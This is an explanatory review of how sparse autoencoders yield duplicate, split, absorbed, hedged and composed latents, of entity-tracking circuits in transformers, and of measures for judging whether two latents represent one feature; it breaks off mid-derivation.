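# Identifying duplicate and split features and entity-tracking circuits in neural networks

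## Features, circuits and what it means to find the same one twice

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a neural network's internal computations produce its behaviour. Researchers look for features and circuits. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as "this text is in French". A circuit is a set of the network's parts that together carry out one behaviour. Researchers find both with search procedures, which can return the same feature or circuit more than once, or return one in pieces. Telling these cases apart takes some work, because nobody has a list of a trained network's true features to check the results against.

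### Inside a transformer

Most of this research concerns transformers, the network design behind current language models. A transformer reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token. It turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. The running vector at each token position is the residual stream. Every layer reads from it and adds its own output to it, so that Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, can write the stream after layer $\ell$ as a plain sum:

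$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} \left(\text{Attn}_k + \text{MLP}_k\right)$$

Here $h_0$ is the vector for the input token, and $\text{Attn}_k$ and $\text{MLP}_k$ are what the attention and MLP halves of layer $k$ add. The formula leaves out some rescaling steps.

The first half of a layer consists of attention heads, which move information between token positions. At each position, a head computes a weight for that position and every earlier one, then copies in information from the positions with large weights. Researchers say that the head "attends to" those positions. The second half, the multilayer perceptron or MLP, works on each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function to each resulting number, and multiplies by a second matrix. The function's outputs are the activations of the layer's neurons. A common choice of function is ReLU,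 which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero.

### Why single neurons make poor units

Many neurons are hard to label because they respond to several unrelated things, a property called polysemanticity. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes one neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

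The usual explanation is superposition, in which the network represents more features than it has dimensions. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) studied this by training small ReLU networks on artificial data. Superposition helps when features are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most inputs. The drawback is interference, because the features' directions must overlap and reading one feature also picks up traces of the others.

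A case with two features and one dimension shows how this can work. Let $f_1$ and $f_2$ be the non-negative strengths of the two features, and let the network store the single number $h = f_1 - f_2$. When at most one feature is present, $\text{ReLU}(h) = f_1$ and $\text{ReLU}(-h) = f_2$. Errors arise only on inputs that contain both features, and these become very rare as the features become sparse. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with linear readouts, which all leave at least half of each feature's variance unexplained.

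Polysemantic neurons do not prove superposition. Two features in a two-neuron layer can lie at right angles and still each involve both neurons, if their directions run diagonally to the neuron axes. Bricken and colleagues give a different counterexample, with a single on-off neuron and four equally common features that never occur together, each followed by a different next token. If the neuron fires for only one feature, the best achievable prediction loss is about 0.8. If it fires for two, the loss falls to about 0.7, so training favours the polysemantic neuron. Superposition in large language models remains a hypothesis, as Barez and colleagues stress, but most of the tools rely on it.

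### The sparse autoencoder

If features are directions in activation space, and few of them are present at a time, then one can try to recover them from the activations alone. The standard tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that learns to rebuild a model's activations from a few active units out of many. In the version of Bricken and colleagues, the encoder computes

$$\mathbf{f} = \text{ReLU}\left(W_e(\mathbf{x} - \mathbf{b}_d) + \mathbf{b}_e\right),$$

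the decoder computes

$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = W_d\,\mathbf{f} + \mathbf{b}_d,$$

and training minimises the average over the data of

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert \mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert \mathbf{f} \rVert_1 .$$

The vector $\mathbf{x}$ holds the $n$ activations that the autoencoder receives, and $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$ is its reconstruction of them. The vector $\mathbf{f}$ has $m$ entries, where $m$ is usually much larger than $n$. $W_e$ and $W_d$ are the encoder and decoder matrices, and $\mathbf{b}_e$ and $\mathbf{b}_d$ are learned offsets. The first term of the loss measures the reconstruction error. The second sums the entries of $\mathbf{f}$, which the ReLU keeps from being negative, and the constant $\lambda$ weights that sum. Counting the nonzero entries would measure sparsity more directly, but the gradient of that count is zero wherever it is defined, so gradient-based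 training could not reduce it. Each column of $W_d$ must have length one because otherwise training could lower the penalty by shrinking every entry of $\mathbf{f}$ and lengthening the columns to compensate, without making $\mathbf{f}$ any sparser.

Each of the $m$ units is called a latent. Its activation on an input is its entry in $\mathbf{f}$, and its decoder direction is its column of $W_d$. A latent fires when its activation is above zero. The full set of latents is called a dictionary, and $m$ is its width. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries with widths from 512 to 131,072 on the 512 neurons of a one-layer transformer.

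In this section, a feature is part of the model under study, and a latent is a unit learned by the tool used to study it. The literature often uses one word for both, which makes it impossible to state that two latents stand for one feature. Bricken and colleagues call their learned units "features", and *Position* (2025), which argues for sparse autoencoders as instruments of discovery, uses "feature", "activation", "neuron" and "dimension" interchangeably. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) separates the terms, defining a latent in its glossary as something the autoencoder has learned, as opposed to a feature of the data.

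It is unclear whether a model has a definite set of features to count. Bricken and colleagues conjecture that it does, and that dictionary learning with unlimited width would return it. Leask and colleagues doubt that sparse autoencoders can find a unique, complete set of indivisible features, and they are unsure whether one exists. If none exists, "the same feature" has a meaning only at a chosen level of detail.

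### Duplicate, split, absorbed and composed latents

Duplicate latents are two or more latents that represent the same feature. Leask and colleagues show a pair from two dictionaries of different widths, which they trained on one layer of the language model GPT-2 Small. Both latents fire strongly on the same inputs, and their decoder directions have a cosine similarity of 0.99, where 1 means the same direction and 0 a right angle. Duplicates can also occur within one dictionary, and the loss above does not rule them out. Two latents with identical directions, each firing at half strength, reconstruct $\mathbf{x}$ as well as one latent at full strength, and their combined penalty is the same.

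In feature splitting, several latents of a larger dictionary divide up a feature that one latent holds in a smaller dictionary. Bricken and colleagues first reported it, using the example of base64, a way of writing arbitrary data as a string of letters, digits and a few symbols. Their dictionary of width 512 has a single latent for base64 text, while the one of width 4,096 has three and the one of width 16,384 has many more. Of the three, one prefers letters and one prefers digits. The third fires on base64 strings that decode to ordinary text characters (ASCII), which the researchers worked out after noticing that it responded to a token that encodes six spaces in a row. The split is therefore partly a discovery about the model, but the difference between the letter and digit latents has a more mundane source. The digit latent differs mostly in predicting that the next token will not be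 a digit, probably because the tokeniser merges neighbouring digits into one token.

Splits do not always form a tree, since Bricken and colleagues also saw latents merge between a smaller dictionary and a larger one. The general latent can also disappear. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives the example of a "punctuation marks" latent that splits into separate latents for commas, periods and question marks, leaving none for punctuation in general, even if the model's behaviour depends on that broader category.

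Feature absorption is harder to notice. A general latent fails to fire on some of its cases because a more specific latent represents its direction there. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes a latent for tokens starting with S in a dictionary for Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model. The latent fires on nearly all the S tokens shown in the paper, but not on "short". A latent specific to "short" fires there instead, and its decoder direction contains a component of "starts with S". Activating one latent instead of two lowers the sparsity penalty. The paper also reports an ordinary split, with one latent for tokens that start with a lower-case "l" and another for capital "L". Chanin and colleagues consider that kind fairly harmless, since anyone who inspects the two latents can see what each covers. With absorption, the general latent's own examples don't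 show the cases it misses.

The last kind is the composed latent, which stands for a combination of features that the model may represent separately. Leask and colleagues illustrate it with three colours and three shapes. A small dictionary can cover these with six latents, so a blue square activates two of them, "blue" and "square". A larger dictionary can have a latent for each of the nine combinations, so a blue square activates only one. This is sparser but adds no information about colours or shapes.

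### Four places to look

A duplicate latent within one dictionary is usually a nuisance, because it takes up room and clutters the description of the model. But a latent that reappears in a separately trained dictionary is less likely to be an accident of one run. Bricken and colleagues compared dictionaries from two transformers that differed only in their random seeds. They matched each latent in the first dictionary to the closest one in the second, and the median correlation between the activations of these pairs was 0.72, compared with 0.46 for the neurons of the two transformers.

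The same feature can appear in several layers because each layer adds to the residual stream, so whatever one layer writes tends to be there for the next. Separate dictionaries for two layers may then each devote a latent to the same feature. To address this, Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024) introduced the crosscoder in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*. This variant of the sparse autoencoder reads several layers at once and gives each latent a separate decoder direction for every layer, so that one latent can represent one feature across layers. In practice, however, *fmxcoders* reports that only one or two layers, on average, effectively drive a latent's activation in standard crosscoders.

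The fourth place is the sequence of tokens, where circuits become relevant. As a model processes text about a person, a parcel or a box, it has to keep information about that entity available, and several signals at several token positions may carry that information.

### Boxes, and the circuit behind an answer

Entity tracking is the ability to keep track of what is true of each entity as a text unfolds. Suppose a prompt describes an apple in Box F, a computer in Box Q and a document in Box X, then ends with "Box F contains the". To continue correctly with "apple", the model needs a binding, a link between an entity and its attributes, which here connects the box to the object in it. If another sentence moves the computer into Box F, the original binding is no longer enough, because Box Q is now empty and the correct answer for Box F includes both the apple and the computer.

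Kim and Schuster (2023), in *Entity Tracking in Language Models*, turned such prompts into a standard test. Each scenario has seven boxes, which hold at most three objects each, followed by twelve operations that add, remove or move objects. They query every box at the start and after each operation, which gives 7 × 13 = 91 prompts per scenario. They chose this artificial setting to avoid a problem in an earlier experiment, where a probe (a simple classifier trained on a model's activations) had seemed to identify the contents of beakers of coloured liquid with about 75% accuracy. Kim and Schuster showed that most of those beakers had never changed or had just been emptied, and that the probe's accuracy on the rest was 3.1%. The box task therefore has no instruction that simply empties a box.

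Of the models that Kim and Schuster tested by prompting, only GPT-3.5, whose training data included code, did well when the boxes' contents changed. This result doesn't establish how well language models track entities in general. *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models* (2026) argues that following objects between numbered boxes is unlike the tracking that ordinary reading requires, and finds that much smaller models succeed on natural stories, where people make mistakes too. The box task is still useful for interpretability research because its prompts are uniform, and a researcher can change one object or one box and know what the new answer should be.

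Barez and colleagues define a circuit as a part of the model's computational graph. Its nodes are components such as attention heads, or representational units such as features, and its edges are the flow of information between them. Researchers usually find circuits by intervention, replacing activations in one run with activations from another and measuring how the output changes. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (Tang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a circuit for the box task with four groups of heads at three token positions: an earlier mention of the box, its mention in the query, and the final token. The groups pass along the object's position in the text, among other information, and only the last group retrieves the object itself. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) lists forty heads in that last group alone for a 7-billion-parameter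 model from LLaMA, Meta's open model family. The list doesn't show whether these heads do the same job on the same inputs, which determines whether they are one mechanism or forty.

### What a wrong count costs

Someone who wants to know when a model represents a property may watch just one latent. Chanin and colleagues measured how well the "starts with S" latent detects that first letter and got an F1 of 0.81, where 1 means no false alarms and no misses. The latent misses the word "short", which is harmless, but they point out that the same kind of gap would matter in a detector for bias or deceptive behaviour.

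To test whether a model uses a feature, researchers often switch off the corresponding latent and see whether the model's behaviour changes. If a duplicate latent carries the same feature, the behaviour may persist, and the researchers may wrongly conclude that the feature plays no part in it.

In a circuit diagram whose nodes are latents, three base64 latents appear as three causes where a coarser dictionary would show one. If each accounts for a third of the effect, a researcher who keeps only the nodes above some threshold may drop all three, even though their combined effect would have been among the largest in the diagram. A composed latent causes the opposite error, because a single "blue square" node hides the possibility that the model handles colour and shape through separate paths.

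## Theory and toy models: why sparse dictionaries split, absorb and merge features

In a toy model, researchers train a sparse autoencoder on artificial activations built from features they chose. They know which latents the dictionary should contain, so any mismatch comes from the autoencoder or its training. Most mismatches arise because the loss rewards sparsity, and a dictionary with one latent per feature is often not the sparsest one that reconstructs the data. Merged latents in narrow dictionaries are the exception, since they come from the reconstruction term.

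### Absorption in numbers

Let $\mathbf{u}$ and $\mathbf{v}$ be orthogonal unit vectors. The vector $\mathbf{u}$ represents a parent feature, such as "starts with S", and $\mathbf{v}$ represents a child feature, such as "is the word *short*", which never occurs without the parent. Suppose 20% of inputs contain the parent alone, 5% contain both, and the rest contain neither.

A faithful dictionary has one latent with decoder direction $\mathbf{u}$ and one with $\mathbf{v}$. An absorbing dictionary keeps $\mathbf{u}$ but replaces $\mathbf{v}$ with $(\mathbf{u}+\mathbf{v})/\sqrt{2}$, which includes the parent direction $\mathbf{u}$.

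| Activation | Share of inputs | Faithful: parent latent, child latent | Absorbing: parent latent, child latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\mathbf{u}$ | 20% | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| $\mathbf{u}+\mathbf{v}$ | 5% | 1, 1 | 0, $\sqrt{2}$ |
| $\mathbf{0}$ | 75% | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

Both dictionaries rebuild every input exactly, but the absorbing one is sparser by two measures. The faithful dictionary uses $0.20 + 2 \times 0.05 = 0.30$ active latents per input on average, and the absorbing one uses 0.25. The L1 penalty, the average sum of the activations, is 0.30 for the faithful dictionary and $0.20 + 0.05\sqrt{2} \approx 0.27$ for the absorbing one.

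For this to work, the parent latent must not activate on $\mathbf{u}+\mathbf{v}$. An encoder direction of $\mathbf{u}-\mathbf{v}$ achieves this, because its dot product with $\mathbf{u}$ is 1 and its dot product with $\mathbf{u}+\mathbf{v}$ is 0. The latent's decoder direction is still exactly $\mathbf{u}$, so someone who looked only at the decoder would see nothing wrong.

Chanin and colleagues prove that a continuous path leads downhill from the faithful dictionary to the absorbing one. They give the parent latent the encoder direction $\mathbf{u}-\delta\mathbf{v}$ and the child latent the decoder direction $\mathbf{v}+\delta\mathbf{u}$, where $\delta$ runs from 0 (no absorption) to 1 (full absorption). When both features are present, the parent latent fires at $1-\delta$ and the child latent at 1, and the reconstruction is

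$$(1-\delta)\,\mathbf{u} + (\mathbf{v}+\delta\,\mathbf{u}) = \mathbf{u}+\mathbf{v}$$

for every $\delta$. If $q_1$ is the share of inputs with the parent alone and $q_2$ the share with both, the L1 cost is $q_1 + q_2(2-\delta)$, which falls steadily as $\delta$ grows. In the example it drops from 0.30 to 0.25 rather than 0.27, because the proof lets the child latent's decoder column grow longer than one. With columns of length one, the cost is $q_1 + q_2\,(1-\delta+\sqrt{1+\delta^2})$. This also falls all the way, so the conclusion stands. The proof covers only this family of dictionaries, however, and doesn't establish that training ends up in it.

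### What training finds

Chanin and colleagues trained dictionaries of four latents on activations built from four feature directions at right angles in a 50-dimensional space. Feature 0 occurred on 25% of inputs and the other three on 5% each. Training used the L1 loss and 100 million activations. When the features occurred independently, the dictionary recovered all four. They then made feature 1 occur only together with feature 0, still on 5% of inputs, matching the frequencies in the example above. The latent for feature 0 then did not fire when feature 1 was present, and the decoder direction of the latent for feature 1 was the sum of the two features. Features 2 and 3 still had clean latents. *Toy Models of Feature Absorption in SAEs* (2024), a forum post about the same set-up, lists an activation of 1.42 for the absorbing latent, almost exactly $\sqrt{2}$.

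Full absorption depends on the parent and child features keeping a fixed ratio of strengths, because the absorbing latent has only one direction. When Chanin and colleagues let the parent's strength vary a little, the parent latent supplied the remainder. With the child at full strength, it fired at 0.22 for a parent of strength 1.00, at 0.12 for 0.90, and not at all for 0.75. They call this partial absorption. It also appeared when the hierarchy was imperfect: if 5% of the child's occurrences came without the parent, the parent latent fired at 0.67 instead of 1.00 when both were present. In the forum post's version of that test, raising the L1 coefficient from 0.005 to 0.02 reduced this activation to zero.

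Replacing the L1 penalty does not remove the problem. A batch TopK autoencoder instead keeps only the largest activations in each batch, $k$ per input on average. Chanin and colleagues trained one with $k = 2$ on twelve features and found the same pattern. Using one fewer active latent for one feature leaves a latent available to reconstruct another.

Even a dictionary that started out faithful would not stay so. Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, derives a condition that any local optimum of the L1 problem must meet, assuming that each input gets the best possible activations instead of those a ReLU encoder can compute. For two latents, the condition works as follows. Rescale the second latent's activation so that its mean is 0 and its lowest value is −1. Then consider only the inputs on which the first latent is silent. Minus the cosine similarity of the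 two decoder directions must lie within the range of the rescaled values on those inputs. (With more latents, the range becomes a convex hull, the smallest convex region around the points.)

In the faithful dictionary, the child latent is always inactive when the parent latent is. Its rescaled value on those inputs is therefore always −1, and the condition would require a cosine similarity of 1 between two directions at right angles. The absorbing dictionary meets the condition because each of its latents is active on some inputs where the other is inactive. Dorrell's general rule is that an optimal latent is never active only when another is. A split such as the one in base64 text is therefore no evidence that the network lacks a general base64 feature, since the method would have divided a hierarchy anyway.

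*A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) reaches a compatible result by a different approach. Its theorem connects hierarchical concepts to absorbing patterns at partial minima, which are points where changing only the encoder, or only the decoder, cannot lower the loss. In its example, one latent responds to Border Collies and another to the three remaining dog breeds. The theorem would explain why absorption persists even with careful training.

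### Why splitting costs nothing

Suppose a latent fires at strength 1 on 100 inputs, and we replace it with two latents that have the same decoder direction and each fire on a different half of those inputs. The reconstruction stays the same, each input still has one active latent, and the activations still sum to 100, so neither L1 nor TopK discourages the duplication. TopK does discourage duplicates that fire together at half strength, because they use two of the $k$ places.

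In practice the two halves will differ somewhat, and splitting then lowers the sparsity penalty. Suppose each half has its own extra component, with strength 0.5 and at right angles to the shared feature. A general latent plus a latent for each extra component gives a penalty of 1.5 per input. Two split latents, each pointing along the sum of the shared feature and one extra component, give $\sqrt{1.25} \approx 1.12$. This kind of splitting is absorption extended to every case of the parent, so the general latent is no longer needed and none remains.

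In *C2R*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) treat splitting and absorption as one problem in this way. They prove, for a pair of latents, that L1 and TopK both favour the split or absorbing version over the alternative when the two reconstruct the inputs equally well. This condition matters because a latent with a fixed direction can match the reconstruction exactly only if its components keep a fixed ratio. When the inputs contain only the shared feature, L1 favours neither version.

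Jin and colleagues trace the problem to penalties computed separately on each input, which don't register when a feature activates different latents on different inputs. Their alternative takes the square root of the sum of each latent's squared activations across a batch, then adds up the results for all latents. The penalty is then $\sqrt{100} = 10$ for one latent that fires on 100 inputs, but $2\sqrt{50} \approx 14.1$ for two latents that fire on 50 inputs each. The new penalty also reverses the order of the two dictionaries in the absorption example. Per 100 inputs, it is $\sqrt{25}+\sqrt{5} \approx 7.2$ for the faithful dictionary and $\sqrt{20}+\sqrt{10} \approx 7.6$ for the absorbing one. Applied to random pairs of latents, such a penalty would merge unrelated features, so they weight it by the similarity of decoder directions. Their guarantee also depends on a condition about the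 relative strength of the parent and the residual, which held for 88.1% of the 4,555 absorption pairs they checked in trained dictionaries.

The encoder limits which splits are possible. In *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) define a concept as a set of inputs and ask when latents can identify that set. A ReLU latent fires on one side of a flat boundary, so one latent can separate a concept from everything else only if the convex hull of the concept's inputs doesn't meet the convex hull of all other inputs. Several latents firing together can do more, because each can exclude a different region, but they still fail if other inputs lie inside the concept's hull. The theorems describe what suitable latents could represent, but training may not find those latents.

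### Composed latents and very wide dictionaries

Latents can combine features even without a hierarchy. In the earlier example of three colours and three shapes, blue does not imply square. But if the colour and shape directions are at right angles and each has strength 1, the L1 penalty per input is 2 for the dictionary of six latents and only $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$ for the dictionary of nine combinations.

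Composition can also leave other features without a latent. Till (2024), in *Do sparse autoencoders find "true features"?*, considers a dictionary with three latents for two common features and one rare one. The common features often occur together, so the dictionary may use its third latent for their combination and omit the rare feature. Whether this lowers the loss depends on the features' frequencies and on $\lambda$, the weight of the sparsity penalty. With perpendicular features of strength 1, a combined latent lowers the loss by $(2-\sqrt{2})\lambda \approx 0.59\lambda$ each time the common pair occurs, while omitting the rare feature raises it by $1-\lambda$ each time that feature occurs. At $\lambda = 0.1$, the pair would have to be about fifteen times as common as the rare feature for the combined latent to lower the loss overall. A lower $\lambda$ raises that threshold, but it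 also weakens the general pressure towards sparse latents.

*Broken Latents*, a follow-up to the forum post on absorption, trained a dictionary of eight latents on four independent features, each present on 20% of inputs. Two of the four extra latents died, as they should have. One duplicated another latent, and the last represented features 0 and 1 together. When both were present, only the combined latent fired. A dictionary of exactly the right width had recovered independent features without error, so the duplicate and combined latents here come from excess width alone.

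Nobody knows the right dictionary width for a language model, and Leask and colleagues found that latents of larger dictionaries often decompose into combinations of latents from smaller ones. Mathematically, this process has no natural end. If all decoder columns have length one, the L1 penalty for reconstructing an activation $\mathbf{x}$ exactly is at least $\lVert\mathbf{x}\rVert_2$, by the triangle inequality, and only latents that point exactly along $\mathbf{x}$ reach that minimum. The dictionary with the lowest penalty therefore has a latent for every direction in the data, a limit that Dorrell derives formally. This counts against the conjecture of Bricken and colleagues that dictionary learning with unlimited width would return the model's true features, because it would return a list of the activations instead.

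A real autoencoder may not reach that point. In the discussion of his post, Till objected that a single-layer encoder could not stop latents from firing on neighbouring directions unless all inputs had equal magnitude. Dorrell's argument avoids this difficulty by assuming ideal activations.

### Hedging in narrow dictionaries

*Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) shows that when a dictionary has too few latents, a latent picks up parts of correlated features that have no latent of their own. The paper calls this hedging and attributes it to the reconstruction error.

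The parent and child from the absorption example show why. Allow only one latent. If it points along $\mathbf{u}$, it reconstructs the parent perfectly and misses the child, for an average squared error of 0.05. Now tilt it towards $\mathbf{v}$ by an angle $\theta$. The error on the parent alone rises from 0 to $\sin^2\theta$, and the error on both together falls from 1 to $1-\sin 2\theta$, so the average is

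$$E(\theta) = 0.20\,\sin^2\theta + 0.05\,(1-\sin 2\theta).$$

The error is smallest, at 0.038, when $\tan 2\theta = 1/2$, which makes $\theta$ about 13 degrees. At that angle the latent contains 0.24 times as much of the child as of the parent. *Feature Hedging* reports a measured ratio of about a quarter for a single-latent dictionary trained with these frequencies.

A stronger sparsity penalty does not prevent hedging here, because the child never occurs without the parent and so never makes the latent fire on an additional input. When the features were merely correlated, a high penalty prevented hedging. When they were anti-correlated, the latent acquired a negative component of the missing feature, and the penalty again made no difference. When they were independent, the latent contained no component of the missing feature, although that feature appeared in the decoder's offset at a strength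 equal to its frequency.

Hedging adds a component of another feature to both a latent's encoder and its decoder, whereas absorption adds an exception to the parent latent's encoder and leaves its decoder intact. Absorption gets worse in wider dictionaries, and hedging gets worse in narrower ones. Matryoshka autoencoders counter absorption by requiring the first few latents to reconstruct the activations on their own, but those latents hedge because they form a narrow dictionary.

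The researchers also looked for hedging in language models. They added 64 latents to a trained dictionary, continued training, and measured how far the old decoder directions moved within the space spanned by the new ones, beyond what random directions would give. If the old latents had contained parts of the newly represented features, they should lose those parts during the added training. On Gemma 2 2B, with widths from 128 to 65,536, the movement was largest at 4,096 latents and below, and it did not reach zero at any width. Because the test doesn't require knowing the true features, it is more informative about real dictionaries than the single-latent experiments. The results mean that a latent's direction depends partly on which other features have latents, which matters when comparing dictionaries.

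### Features that are curves or subspaces

These examples all assume that a feature is a single direction that varies only in strength. Some features have more structure. In several language models, for example, the activations for the months of the year lie on a ring, which needs at least two dimensions. Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, explain what an ordinary dictionary does with such a feature.

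If inputs lie on a circle of radius 1 and only one latent can be active per input, a latent can reconstruct a point with error at most $\varepsilon$ only if its direction is within $\arcsin\varepsilon$ of that point. For a maximum error of 0.1, each latent covers an arc of about 11.5 degrees, so covering the circle takes 32 latents; for 0.01, it takes 315. If two latents could be active at once, three directions spaced 120 degrees apart would reconstruct every point exactly.

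The general version is a covering number, the smallest number $N$ of decoder directions that can rebuild every value of the feature to within $\varepsilon$. For a feature that occupies $d$ dimensions and has magnitude $t$, with at most $k$ latents active on it, Dalili and Mahdavi prove that

$$N \geq C\left(\frac{t}{\varepsilon}\right)^{(d-k)/k} \qquad \text{for } k < d,$$

where $C$ does not depend on $\varepsilon$. The result requires the feature's values to fill at least a small patch of directions. For the circle, $d = 2$ and $k = 1$, so the exponent is 1 and a tenfold gain in accuracy takes about ten times as many latents. In three dimensions it would take about a hundred times as many. Once $k$ reaches $d$, a basis of $d$ directions is enough (the theorem allows negative coefficients, which ReLU latents don't have).

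Even if enough latents can fire together, the L1 penalty still favours extra ones. Reconstructing a unit vector halfway between two perpendicular basis directions takes activations that sum to $\sqrt{2}$ with the basis, but only 1 with a latent of its own. Dalili and Mahdavi prove that adding any non-basis direction within the feature's subspace lowers the expected loss if $\lambda$ is not too large. They also show that a basis padded with exact duplicates is not a local minimum, because slightly rotating one duplicate lowers the loss. We should therefore expect such a feature to produce families of near-duplicates rather than identical copies. This L1 argument assumes ideal activations and does not establish what TopK training converges to.

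The number of latents that a curved feature receives also depends on the other features competing for them. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) models training as dividing a fixed number of latents among features. Feature $i$ occurs with frequency $p_i$, receives $n_i$ latents, and leaves a loss of $L_i(n_i)$. The optimal dictionary minimises $\sum_i p_i L_i(n_i)$. A common feature whose loss keeps falling as it gets more latents can therefore take latents that rare features would otherwise use. The model assumes that features lie in perpendicular subspaces and that each latent serves only one of them. The paper acknowledges that absorption violates this.

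Dalili and Mahdavi's alternative replaces single latents with groups. Each group has several decoder directions and switches on or off as a whole, and the sparsity limit applies to the number of active groups. In Mistral-7B, they found 77 ordinary latents that respond to month names, and the twelve dominant ones accounted for 28% of the activation in that set. When they used groups instead, they found eight that respond to month names, and two of those accounted for 67%. Inside one group, the months form a complete ring in calendar order. Removing the part of the activation that lay in that group's subspace cut the probability of a month name from 86.1% to 40.9% in prompts that called for one.

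A further test on GPT-2 Small measured how much information a unit carries about which member of a family is present, such as which weekday a text mentions. A linear classifier was right 86.2% of the time when given one group with six directions, compared with 68.9% when given up to six latents from the best ordinary dictionary. The groups reconstructed the model's activations slightly less well, and written descriptions predicted their activity less accurately.

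The near-duplicate latents for the months are a sign that a single direction is the wrong unit for this feature. Merging them into one latent would lose the distinction between months, while keeping them separate hides the ring the months form. Identifying duplicates among these latents therefore doesn't help.

### From toy features to a model's features

Toy results on absorption can mislead when applied to language models. Absorption requires the encoder and decoder to differ, so *Toy Models of Feature Absorption in SAEs* made them share weights. This eliminated absorption, even with ten features in nine dimensions. On Gemma 2 2B, however, *Broken Latents* still found absorption or something like it in dictionaries with shared weights. In further toy experiments, shared weights prevented absorption when the dictionary had at least as many latents as there were features, but not when it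 had fewer. This may explain the Gemma result, since a language model probably has more features than the dictionary has latents.

Even when researchers choose a toy model's features themselves, those may not be the data's true features. *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models* tested whether the L1 penalty leads to composed latents, using data with two hidden dimensions. A reader pointed out that the data's geometry favoured directions other than the intended features. For points spread evenly over a square, for example, it favours the diagonals over the sides. One of the post's authors agreed in the comments that the first dataset's true features were not the ones assumed, so the autoencoder had not really learned composed features there.

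Researchers can't choose a language model's features as they can a toy model's, so a family of similar latents could be the children of an absorbed parent, combinations of independent features, or pieces of a curve. The network might also store two correlated features along one merged direction, in which case a merged latent would be accurate. The theory shows that each of these structures can produce such latents, but we can't use it to infer the structure from the latents. Dorrell found that real dictionaries satisfy his optimality conditions on their training data and increasingly fail them on more distant data. This supports the theory as an account of what the training objective does, but a dictionary could pass the same test whatever form the model's features took.

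## Measuring whether two latents are the same feature

Two latents can be similar in the direction they add to the model's activations, in the inputs that activate them, or in their effect on the model's output. Each kind of similarity has its own measure, and the same pair can score 1 on one measure and 0 on another.

### Three measures of similarity

Let $j$ and $k$ be two latents from dictionaries trained on the same layer of the same model. Latent $j$ has activation $h_j(x)$ on input $x$ and a unit-length decoder direction $d_j$, so it adds $h_j(x)\,d_j$ to the reconstruction. In *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026) set out three measures, in which $\mathbb{E}$ denotes an average over inputs.

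The decoder cosine compares directions:

$$s_{\text{dec}}(j,k) = d_j \cdot d_k .$$

The cosine similarity between two latents' decoder directions can be computed from the dictionaries' weights alone, without any data. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, use it to measure redundancy. They reason that a latent's activation shows how much the latent is used on an input, while its decoder direction specifies what it represents. The cosine is meaningful only if both directions lie in the same space, so it can't be used to compare latents from different models. For those, *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Universal Feature Spaces Across Large Language Models* (2024) pairs latents by the correlation of their activations.

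Co-activation compares firing patterns. Let $w_j$ be the mean of latent $j$'s squared activation, which is called its energy. Then

$$\rho(j,k) = \frac{\mathbb{E}[h_j h_k]}{\sqrt{w_j\,w_k}} .$$

Activations are never negative, so co-activation runs from 0, when the latents never fire together, to 1, when their activations are proportional on every input. Unlike the usual correlation coefficient, it does not subtract the means, so unrelated latents score above 0. If two latents fire independently, each at strength 1 on a share $p$ of inputs, their co-activation is $p^2/p = p$. This hardly matters for latents that fire on one token in ten thousand, but latents that fire on a quarter of tokens score 0.25 by chance. Some researchers also call this measure "cosine similarity". *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs* (2024) advises against the name because the measure does not depend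 on the angle between decoder directions.

The third measure, effect similarity, compares what happens to the output when each latent is absent. Let $a(x)$ be the model's activation at the layer in question, and let $F$ stand for the rest of the network, which turns that activation into an output such as the logits (the model's scores for each possible next token). Removing latent $j$ changes the output by

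$$e_j(x) = F\big(a(x) - h_j(x)\,d_j\big) - F\big(a(x)\big),$$

and the effect similarity is

$$s_{\text{eff}}(j,k) = \frac{\mathbb{E}[e_j \cdot e_k]}{\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\lVert e_j\rVert^2\;\mathbb{E}\lVert e_k\rVert^2}} .$$

This measure ranges from −1, for opposite effects, to 1. It takes the most compute of the three, because the later layers have to run again for every latent.

### How far the measures can disagree

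Suvorikova and colleagues prove with two examples that decoder cosine and co-activation place no constraint on each other, even when the dictionaries reconstruct their inputs exactly. In the first example, every activation lies along a single direction $g$ with varying strength $z$. One latent fires when $z \leq 2$ and another when $z > 2$, both with decoder direction $g$, so their decoder cosine is 1 and their co-activation is 0. In the second, every activation has the form $z(g_1 + g_2)$, where $g_1$ and $g_2$ are orthogonal. One latent has decoder direction $g_1$, the other has $g_2$, and both always fire at strength $z$, so their decoder cosine is 0 and their co-activation is 1.

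Effect similarity draws on both properties. Suppose the rest of the network is linear apart from a constant, so that $F(a) = Ja + b$ for a fixed matrix $J$. Removing latent $j$ then changes the output by $-h_j(x)\,Jd_j$. The activations and directions separate in the formula, leaving

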